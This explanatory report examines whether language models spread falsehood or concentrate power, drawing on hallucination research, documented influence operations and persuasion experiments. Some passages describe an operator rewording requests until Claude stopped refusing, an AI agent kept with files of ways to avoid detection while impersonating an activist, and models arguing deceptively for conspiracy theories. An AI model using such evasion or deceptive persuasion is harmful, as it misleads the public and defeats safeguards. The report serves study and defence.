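# Could large language models spread falsehood at scale or concentrate power?

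## What are the two worries, and what would have to be true for each?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. A chatbot is an LLM set up for conversation. The American company OpenAI released the best-known chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Researchers and campaigners have two long-standing worries about these programs. One is that they will fill news sites, social media and search results with plausible falsehoods, making it harder for societies to establish what is true. The other is that they will concentrate wealth and political power in few hands. Each worry is an argument with several steps, and the evidence is much better for some steps than others.

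### How language models produce falsehoods

Training begins with pretraining, in which the program predicts the next word from the text so far, over and over, an enormous number of times. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early LLM, this way on eight million web pages, according to the company's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The resulting program can continue almost any text in the same manner. In post-training, the second stage, developers shape how the model behaves, for instance by rewarding helpful answers.

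The prediction exercise does not separate true text from false. A program that has learned the form of a news report can write one about an event that never happened. OpenAI described GPT-2 as "chameleon-like" because it adopted the style and content of whatever text it received. Developers now train models to refuse some requests for false reports, but the refusals do not always work. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes studies in which people obtained fake news from models despite the safeguards.

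Models also produce falsehoods that nobody requested. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Researchers call such confident errors hallucinations, and Kalai and colleagues trace them to both stages of training. For pretraining, they compare writing statements with sorting them. Imagine a pile of plausible statements, half of them valid and half of them errors. Any language model can serve as a sorter, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove this inequality:

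err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of errors in what the model writes, and err_iiv is the share of the pile that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). |V|/|E| is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the true frequencies, and Kalai and colleagues argue that it is small after pretraining. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. So a model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones will also write false ones, even if every sentence in its training text was true. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

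A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid the problem, and post-training could in principle teach a model to give that answer when it should. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses will outscore one that expresses doubt. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that post-training also contributes because the people who rate a model's answers prefer answers that agree with them. It also cites some grounds for hope, since larger models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

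Chatbots now have a very large audience. OpenAI reported more than a billion active users in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). By September the company's figure was 1.2 billion a week. That figure probably overstates the number of people, because OpenAI acknowledges in a research footnote that someone with several accounts or devices may be counted more than once, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*. People also increasingly use chatbots to look things up. OpenAI says ChatGPT gets about one search-like query for every five that Google handles, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) notes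 that the company has not explained the comparison.

### Falsehood, shared knowledge and power

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. DeepSeek's invented birthdays are misinformation. A forged news report about a candidate is disinformation when the forger spreads it, but not when a reader who believes it passes it on. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. This definition covers true messages as well as false ones, so a government that runs fake local accounts to post accurate statistics is conducting an influence operation.

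The first worry is that language models could damage a society's epistemic foundations, meaning the sources, institutions and habits it uses to find out what is true and agree on it. These include newspapers, courts, statistical offices and the habit of checking a surprising claim before repeating it. Goldstein and colleagues distinguish two ways an influence operation can do this damage. Its content can persuade people of something or distract them from something else. The operation can also make people suspect that any given message might be fake, so that they come to doubt credible sources too.

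Definitions of power usually start from the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined it as the probability that a person in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. Power in this sense is a matter of degree and is always held in relation to someone else. It therefore differs from wealth, since a company can earn a fortune by selling people what they want and still lose every dispute with its regulator. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs adapt Weber slightly, defining power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". Because of the word "including", their definition also covers cases where nobody resists. Those cases could be important with LLMs, because an actor who shapes what people believe may never meet any resistance. Stead and Hobbs therefore count control over facts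 and knowledge as a form of power, alongside economic, political and military power. Power concentration is a shift that leaves fewer people able to secure the outcomes they want over the resistance of others.

### How the worries took shape

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the full model. Its staff feared that people would use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online and automate fake posts on social media. The model was weak by later standards. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and only about half of its samples were reasonable even on familiar subjects. That May the company moved to what it called a staged release, in which it would publish small versions first and larger ones after seeing how people used them. MIT Technology Review reported that the first version was 8% of the size of the full model and the next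 about a quarter, while selected research institutions studied the full one.

According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, OpenAI later said it had found no malicious uses of the versions then available. This is modest reassurance, since it covers only the smaller models and misuse that somebody noticed. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, so withholding it had done little more than delay its spread.

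Research on automated influence operations developed alongside these releases. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published *Truth, Lies, and Automation* in May 2021. That October, it held a workshop with OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory for 30 experts on AI, influence operations and policy, which led to a report by Goldstein and colleagues. They judged with high confidence that language models would be useful to propagandists. Making text cheaper to produce would draw in more propagandists. A model could write for audiences whose language and culture the propagandist did not know. It could also word each message differently, which would remove the copied-and-pasted text that had often helped investigators catch campaigns. They were far less sure how much any of this would change what people think. A propagandist, they observed, needs a capable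 model, access to it, a way to distribute the text, and an audience that the text affects. An LLM does not by itself supply the last two.

Both worries reached a wide public on 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, now 31,810, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They asked, "Should we let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth?" and wrote in the same paragraph that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". They did not explain how text that is cheap to produce would lead to a misinformed public, or how a laboratory's success would lead to illegitimate power.

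### The two arguments, step by step

The argument about falsehood needs all of the following:

1. LLMs make false or misleading content cheaper to produce.
2. People therefore produce more of it.
3. The extra content reaches an audience.
4. The audience believes it.
5. People act on the false belief, or they stop trusting sources that are accurate.

The argument about power needs these:

1. Only a few actors control the most capable models.
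2. That control brings them wealth or influence.
3. The wealth or influence turns into political power.
4. The usual checks on power fail to stop them.

An argument that depends on several steps is no more probable than its least probable step. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of the steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. For illustration, five steps at 80% each give about 33%. Lowering one step to 5% reduces the total to about 2%, and even if the other four were certain, the total would be only 5%. It is easy to demonstrate that LLMs make plausible text cheap to produce, but repeating the demonstration would not show whether anyone reads the text.

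Sceptics of the falsehood argument doubt that falsehoods written by LLMs would reach many people or change what they believe. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* reports that the vast majority of misinformation stories reach only a handful of people. If the difficulty of writing such stories was never what limited their spread, making them easier to write should change little. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet*, argue that mass persuasion is hard with any tool. Spending on the 2024 US elections passed $15 billion, yet the better studies find that political advertising barely sways voters. Most of that evidence concerns advertising, and experiments have since tested more directly whether LLMs can change people's beliefs.

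These objections are good, but they leave two gaps. One is that people can lose trust in accurate sources without believing any falsehood, just by hearing that fakes are everywhere. Simon and Altay themselves cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. This is more reassuring about gullibility than about trust, because people who already doubt true news too much would be worse off doubting it more.

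The other way to reach readers is through the chatbots themselves. People who ask a chatbot a question are already looking for an answer, so a false or slanted one reaches them without fake accounts or advertising. Whoever controls a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users therefore already has the distribution that propagandists lack. This connects the two worries. The argument about power starts from the premise that only a few people control the chatbots, and that control would also give them the reach needed to spread falsehood at scale, which is otherwise hard to get.

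The argument about power also has weak points. Control of GPT-2 did not stay scarce, as the five replications show. Today's leading models need far more compute, the processing power used to train and run them, and Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. But rich companies do not automatically get their way in politics. The last step in the argument is the most speculative. Rulers have always depended on generals and officials who could turn against them, company heads have depended on boards and senior executives, and ordinary people have been able to withhold their labour. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken each of these checks by doing the work of the people who provide them. This is much harder to test than a claim about market shares because it concerns what more capable systems would make possible.

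### The comparison with a world without LLMs

The harm that LLMs do is the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been without them. Neither the total amount of falsehood nor the total power of technology companies measures that difference. Propaganda managed well enough before. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the United States government had created HIV in a laboratory, and Goldstein and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which 27% of African Americans believed it. (Even that figure lacks a comparison, since some of those people might have come to suspect the government without Soviet help.)

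Counts of AI-written falsehoods are especially easy to misread. Suppose a propaganda office replaces its writers with an LLM and keeps posting the same number of messages. It saves money and adds no falsehoods, but every post now counts as AI-generated disinformation. Wei and colleagues describe how LLMs are also used to detect and check false claims, and how attackers can exploit this by planting false documents for the checking systems to find. A person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot might otherwise have found a worse one on a forum, or a better one in an encyclopedia.

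Measuring the difference is hard. Goldstein and colleagues warn that clicks and shares are poor proxies for influence, and that nobody can say what a campaign achieved without a clear comparison group. One study they cite compared Twitter users who had interacted with accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organisation, with users who had not, and found no substantial effect on their political attitudes or behaviour. But if LLMs lowered everyone's trust in the news, a comparison between individuals would miss it, because the comparison group's trust would fall as well.

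The argument about power also needs evidence that LLMs make existing concentrations of power worse or harder to undo. The largest technology companies were rich and influential long before ChatGPT, and Stead and Hobbs note that repressive regimes and severe inequality already disempower a great many people.

### Three levels of harm

People on both sides of these debates often speak of "harm" without saying how much. Ordinary harm falls on particular people, such as someone who takes the wrong dose of a medicine because of a chatbot's answer, or a business that overpays because its supplier has few rivals. Institutions would be seriously damaged if millions of citizens couldn't agree on who won an election, or if a company could block any law it disliked. A society could recover from that, though it might take years. In an irreversible catastrophe, it would lose the means to recover.

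Stead and Hobbs define a catastrophic concentration of power by three conditions: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire great power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company with most of the chatbot market would meet part of the first condition and neither of the others. The counterpart for falsehood would be a society so confused that it could no longer notice and correct its own mistakes. That is a far stronger claim than that many people hold false beliefs, which has always been true.

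Evidence of ordinary harm therefore does not establish catastrophe. A thousand documented cases of chatbots misleading people would not show that courts, newspapers and schools had stopped catching errors, let alone that these institutions could never be rebuilt. Evidence that ordinary harm is small does not rule out catastrophe either. Simon and Altay found that the large effects many had predicted for the 2024 elections did not appear, which is evidence about the models of 2024 and how people used them. The scenarios in which a small group seizes lasting control depend on AI replacing workers, soldiers and officials on a large scale, and no election result could test that.

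## How much false content are people producing with language models?

The argument about falsehood starts from the claims that LLMs make false content cheaper and that people therefore produce more of it. LLMs almost certainly do make it cheaper, although how much they save depends on how much checking the operator wants. The evidence that people produce more false content as a result is good for one website and scattered across many others.

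### What a usable item costs

Someone who wants a fake news article pays for drafts that turn out to be useless as well as for the good ones. A simple model of the cost is therefore:

cost per usable item = (g + c) / s

Here g is the cost of generating one item, c is the cost of checking it, and s is the share of items good enough to use.

In an invented example, a human writer charges $40 for an article, an editor spends $5 worth of time checking it, and nine articles in ten are usable. Each usable article costs $45 / 0.9, or $50. If an LLM writes each draft for 2 cents, checking still costs $5, and only half the drafts are usable, each usable article costs $5.02 / 0.5, or about $10.

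That is a fifth of the price of a human-written article, and nearly all of it pays for the editor. If the model were free, the operator would save only another 4 cents. If 90% of its drafts were good enough to pass review, the cost would fall to $5.58. So when people review the drafts, better models save money mainly by reducing the time reviewers spend on unusable ones. If only 10% of drafts were usable, an LLM article would cost as much as a human-written one.

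Refusals also lower the usable share, though often not by much. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator in the Malaysian election business who was refused by the company's model, Claude, and negotiated blander wording until the work could continue.

An article costs 2 cents if the operator publishes every draft without review. This suits a campaign meant only to flood a conversation, but it is risky for one posing as a newspaper, because models sometimes leave their instructions in the text.

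The model covers only writing and checking, which is a large omission. During the 2016 US election, Russia's Internet Research Agency had about 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week at its height, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. That is about two and a half items per person per week, even though many were memes, tweets and comments, which take far less than two days each to produce. Either the count misses a lot of the output, or most of the work was something else, such as running the agency's 470 pages, accounts and groups. Cheap text would have saved such an organisation less than one might think. It matters more to small firms that could never have hired 400 people. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the detection company Alethea, told Axios for *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered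 era* (2025) that generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell disinformation services.

### A propaganda site before and after AI

The website DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet but belonged to a Russian influence operation. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues used it to study what happens when a working propagandist starts using an LLM. They downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before its exposure in December 2023 and analysed the 22,889 articles it had posted between April and November of that year.

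Until 20 September 2023, the operators copied stories word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, and replaced the source's name with their own. From that day, the articles had new wording, but their facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories published elsewhere, now mostly by Fox News and Russian state media. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others ended with model-generated notes stating that the text took a cynical tone about NATO, or favoured Republicans, as the operators had asked. The operators also used the model to score possible source stories for importance, apparently to help choose which to run.

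The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level after the switch to AI. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as the baseline. Using the two slow months would have made the rise look much bigger.

They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics. They used a statistical method that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy of each mixture, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the mixture becomes more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, which they described as almost double. Entropy is also a strange measure of a site's range, because it shows how mixed the individual articles are. A site that covered 28 subjects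 in 28 single-topic articles would score zero. A second program, which scored articles for particular subjects, provides better evidence that coverage changed. Between June and October, the average score for mentioning guns rose from 0.29 to 0.69 and the score for crime from 0.61 to 0.83, while the score for US domestic news fell from 0.57 to 0.39.

To test whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues randomly picked ten of the site's articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and recruited 880 American adults as readers. They asked how far people agreed with an article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement with the claim. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible whichever period's articles they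 had read.

The survey randomly assigned people to articles, so it compares the two sets fairly. It does not establish that the sets were equally persuasive, because a sample of this size could miss a small difference. One set contained human articles that the operators had copied, and the other contained a model's rewrites of other human articles. The survey therefore tested whether a model's rewriting makes persuasive articles less persuasive. Rewriting a persuasive article is easier for a model than inventing a persuasive story.

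The rise in output is harder to interpret. A before-and-after study of one site cannot show what the site would have done without AI. Perhaps the operators got a bigger budget that September and spent part of it on new software. A long slowdown followed by a surge looks like a reorganisation, and the operators changed their sources at the same time. Hamas also attacked Israel 17 days after the switch, which would have given any news site more to publish, though the increase in coverage of guns and crime remained when Wack and colleagues controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine. The researchers had no similar site that never adopted AI to compare it with, and they accept that they cannot rule out other internal changes. Still, the model very likely contributed to the 2.4-fold rise, which began when the operators started using it for the main task.

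Most of the extra articles were slanted rewrites of real news, which made the site look like a real newsroom. This gave cover to more than a dozen entirely fictional stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. These stories did the damage, though they were a tiny share of the 22,889 articles. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people repeated it on social media, including members of the US Congress.

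### What the developers have caught

OpenAI and Anthropic can observe some operations directly because the operators type their plans into the companies' products. Both companies rate the operations they find on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean it spread across more platforms and reached a wider public.

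In June 2026 OpenAI banned two groups of accounts that probably originated in China, as it described in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). The operators of the first probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT write comments and draw comic strips in which supposed Americans complained that data centres were raising their electricity bills, and they posted these beside links to genuine news stories. The second group produced comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI rated the activity Category One, with little or no engagement. (OpenAI builds data centres and was itself a target of the wider network, so it is not a neutral judge of how much such campaigns matter. But here it reported that this one had failed.)

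The August case was more elaborate. Operators in Russia promoted the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) found that ChatGPT had written the social media posts advertising the institute, but none of the articles on its website. The operators had stolen many of those articles from real scholars, including 34 of the 36 that OpenAI sampled. One article about migration carried the name of an Australian professor of food science. The posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

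Two operations that reached real audiences followed in October. OpenAI described them in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. The first, which it named Dark Clark, ran from Russia and targeted Latin America. Its operators ran a research centre through a fictional woman called Mia Clark and hired local researchers who apparently didn't know who employed them. The centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to translate and edit text and to write reports for their superiors, some of which exaggerated the operation's success. They also used it to produce forged "leaked" documents and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the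 government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had reported at that level.

In the Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, the operators pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen real outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles and to write the pitches to editors. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had nearly two million followers on Facebook. The operators also produced batches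 of social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed. OpenAI rated the operation Category Four.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University and is one of the researchers behind the DC Weekly study, as saying the Iranian articles "looked and felt and read authentic". Ahmed calls the articles fabricated. Their bylines certainly were, but the articles could still be accurate, and OpenAI's finding concerned the deception about who wrote them.

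Anthropic's September report covers nine more influence cases, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The table lists some of them with the October cases.

| Operation | Reported by | Known output | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark, run from Russia | OpenAI | Over 60 articles, plus forged documents and recordings | 5 |
| Bogus Bylines, run from Iran | OpenAI | Nearly 100 articles in real outlets | 4 |
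| Russian operator at a radio station in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Daily broadcasts | 4 |
| One man's or woman's fake-news business in rural Bangladesh | Anthropic | At least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines | 3 |
| LKM Company, a French advertising agency | Anthropic | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Pro-government posts in Kenya | Anthropic | Batches of 50 posts | 1 |

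In these cases, output had little relation to reach. The French agency published nearly 9,000 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible response. Dark Clark published fewer than a hundredth as many and provoked official denials. The operations that reached people used outlets that already had an audience, either a radio station or publications whose editors accepted a pitch. Anthropic likewise found that content distributed by state media had the widest genuine reach. OpenAI wrote that its October cases "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making parts of the work easier.

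The Bangladeshi case is the clearest example of mass-produced falsehood. One person rotated through 29 Claude accounts and ran a script named "fake_news_3.py", which requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The output went into videos for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party out of power since 2024. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Anthropic saw matching videos on several channels but found no sign that they had spread further.

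### Why the cases cannot give a total

These reports cover operations that somebody caught on the reporting company's own service. An operator who downloads an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can run, never appears in OpenAI's or Anthropic's records. OpenAI notes that Chinese planners of "cyber special operations" favour Chinese open-weight models on their own machines. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) observes that other operators use several companies' models for different parts of a job. Each company may therefore see only part of the operation.

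The omissions make the total look too small. The cases may also be more impressive than a typical operation, since Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones. Its low ratings for reach are weak evidence of how far some operations would have spread, because it sometimes shut them down before they had time to find an audience.

Evidence from outside the developers gives some support to the claim that propagandists widely use these tools. The NBC News story *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) reports that the analytics company Graphika studied nine established campaigns, including ones it linked to China and Russia, and found that all of them had adopted generative AI, though they often used it badly. This doesn't show how many more falsehoods the campaigns publish as a result, and DC Weekly remains the only one of these cases with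 a measurement from before it adopted AI.

### From bots to AI-run groups

In an older bot network, a person writes a message and software posts it from hundreds of accounts. The accounts cannot hold a conversation, and investigators can find them by searching for repeated text. An LLM could run each account as a separate character. It would read a discussion, decide whether to join in, and write a reply that fits the discussion and the character's past posts. The accounts could also share a memory and a goal, track which arguments worked, and change tactics together without waiting for a person.

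Wei and colleagues review experiments on simulated networks. In some, bots learned by trial and error when to post and how to avoid detection. In others, groups of LLM-run accounts coordinated their posts and comments over many rounds. However, the simulated users may be much easier to fool or to interest than real ones.

In Anthropic's report, the closest real case to a group of accounts that sets its own tactics involved people working for media outlets of the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group. They shared an AI agent (a model set up to carry out tasks over many steps) that kept lasting files of banned words, approved sources and ways to avoid detection. It could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The operators had it read about 8,400 posts by a real activist, copy his style, and hold live political conversations with his contacts,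 who apparently did not know they were talking to an impostor. A committee still approved content and managers reviewed the work, so the operation fell some way short of accounts setting their own tactics.

Other networks are more like older ones with better text. The operator of the Malaysian platform managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, "warmed up" each one to make it look used, and could set how many fake views a politician received. The French agency had more than 250 commenting accounts and created most of them in the same two months. Its websites once published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Even when the wording varies, creation dates, shared hosting and timing can expose a network. Better-hidden groups could exist, and the lack of known cases is weak evidence against them, because the new method is supposed to make networks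 harder to detect.

### How much of the web is AI-written?

For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran a sample of 65,000 English-language web articles through a detector, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. According to the detector, about half of new articles were mostly AI-written by November 2024.

Detectors make two kinds of error. Graphite estimated that its detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of human articles, using articles from before ChatGPT's release, and missed 0.6% of articles that it had generated itself with OpenAI's GPT-4o. If o is the share that the detector flags, f the rate of false alarms and m the rate of misses, the true share is:

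t = (o − f) / (1 − f − m)

Correcting a flagged share of 50% for the detector's errors gives (0.50 − 0.042) / 0.952, or about 48%. Errors of that size barely matter when half of all articles are AI-written. The miss rate is a bigger concern because it was measured on unedited output from one model. The detector may do much worse on text that a person has edited or that a newer model has written.

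Estimates depend even more on how much AI text a page must contain to be counted. The search-marketing company Ahrefs checked 900,000 new pages from April 2025 and reported in *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025) that 74% contained some AI text, but only 2.5% appeared to be entirely AI-written.

The share of social media posts written by AI varies by platform. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that it rose from 1.8% to 37% on the blogging site Medium between January 2022 and October 2024, and from 2.1% to 39% on the question-and-answer site Quora. On the discussion site Reddit, it rose only from 1.3% to 2.5%. The starting figures predate ChatGPT and are probably mostly human posts misclassified as AI, so about half of Reddit's final figure could be error too. All three samples end by May 2025, and the shares may well be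 higher now.

None of these percentages measures falsehood. A detector would flag a shopkeeper's accurate product description but pass the Burke Institute's stolen articles, because human scholars wrote them. It would flag thousands of DC Weekly's rewrites of real news and could not distinguish them from the false yacht story. Estimating the false share would require checking the claims in a random sample of AI-written pages by hand, then doing the same for human-written pages, since people also publish many falsehoods. A count of pages also gives a page that nobody opens the same weight as one that a million people read. Even a page without human readers may have some influence if chatbots draw on it. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) describes a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states that researchers believe was built for that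 purpose.

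## How far can a language model change what people believe?

In paid experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes with an LLM moves people's opinions on a political issue by roughly ten points on a 100-point scale, which is more than skilled human persuaders achieve. When researchers hid the persuasion inside ordinary chatbot use for eight weeks, opinions barely moved. These results are compatible because spreading falsehood at scale requires reaching people as well as convincing them, and nearly all the experiments guarantee an audience by paying people to listen.

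### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose 1,000 people rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree with a proposal to raise the retirement age. Researchers choose half of them at random to talk to a chatbot that argues for the proposal. The others, the control group, talk to a chatbot about something unrelated, such as gardening. Then everyone rates the proposal again. If the first group now averages 58 and the second 48, the persuasive effect is 10 points.

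Random assignment makes the groups alike before the conversation, apart from chance differences. The control conversation shows how much people's answers would have changed anyway, for example from thinking about the question a second time. The first rating makes the estimate more precise, because researchers can compare people who started with similar views.

A ten-point effect can occur when everyone still opposes the proposal but slightly less strongly, so it does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. Some researchers instead report effects in standard deviations, which measure how far people's answers typically lie from the average. If answers in this example had a standard deviation of 25 points, a ten-point effect would be 0.4 standard deviations.

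### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. They report 76,977 participants, but Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the number of people at more than 42,000, so many presumably took part more than once. Participants could leave with full pay after two exchanges, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes.

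Reading a 200-word argument written by OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and having a conversation with the same model moved people 2.9 points more. The researchers then changed the chatbots in several ways to find out what made them more persuasive.

| Change to the chatbot | Added effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more compute in pretraining | 1.6 |
| An instruction to supply facts and evidence | 2.3 |
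| Selecting the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

Telling the model to supply facts produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points from simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could. Some techniques that psychologists recommend did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. One was moral reframing, which means recasting an argument to fit the listener's values.

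The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This is a form of post-training, which increased persuasiveness by up to 51%. OpenAI's own post-training also made a large difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute.

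Personalisation added less than half a point, although it has worried people since the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica claimed to target voters by personality. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear benefit from interaction, but the British experiments did, and because they were much larger, they had a better chance of detecting an effect of a few points.

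These results also matter to the argument about power, because if persuasiveness doesn't depend mainly on size, the richest developers won't necessarily have the most persuasive models. A small open model that can run on a laptop became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o once the researchers added their reply selector. A campaign that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need a leading laboratory's permission or computers.

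### More claims, fewer of them true

The most persuasive chatbots made the most factual claims. Across the instructions, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The changes that produced more claims also tended to make the claims less accurate.

An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional human checkers, rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. But when the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%, and it made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. People who talked to it under that instruction therefore received roughly twice as many true claims (at least 15 instead of 8) and four times as many false ones (at least 9 instead of 2), so they might have learned more while also coming to believe more falsehoods.

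David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* (2025) that a chatbot eventually runs out of good facts if it has to keep producing them. On this view, the persuasion comes from the number of claims, and the false ones are a by-product. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by telling one model to make information up, which did not make it significantly more persuasive. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model was already wrong fairly often and the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

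Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. Models that the researchers allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, even though the facts all favoured one side. People whom the model had argued into a theory rated the model as more informative than did people whom it had argued out of one.

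Telling the models to use only accurate information sharply reduced their power to promote conspiracies. The finding that fabrication adds no persuasive power came from conversations about policy, where most questions have enough true arguments on each side to fill ten minutes. A chatbot that sticks to the truth has few arguments to offer for a conspiracy theory.

A later correction undid the false beliefs, and one of the models tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote a conspiracy. The misled participants also did little to spread what they had heard. When Costello and colleagues asked people to write a mock social media post, the conversations against conspiracies greatly improved the posts, while the conversations in favour had little effect.

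### Against debaters and canvassers

By June 2026 researchers had compared LLMs with professional persuaders and competitive debaters. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 top competitive debaters. Each had reached at least the semifinals of a major international tournament, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The people they were trying to persuade did not know whether they were talking to a human or a machine.

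The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did. Once the researchers allowed for chance, no individual human did better than the models' average.

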